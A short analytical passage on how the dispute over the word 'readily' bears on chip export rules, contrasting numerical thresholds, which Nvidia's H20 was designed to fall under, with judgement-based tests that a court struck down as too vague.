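The dispute over "readily" is also relevant to how governments write chip rules. Under a numerical limit, sellers know exactly what they may ship, but Nvidia was able to design the H20 to fall below one. A test based on judgement is harder to design around, because the regulator can consider what the product is for and how little work is needed to finish it. O'Connor struck down that kind of test as too vague, and a chip maker might raise the same objection if BIS adopted one.
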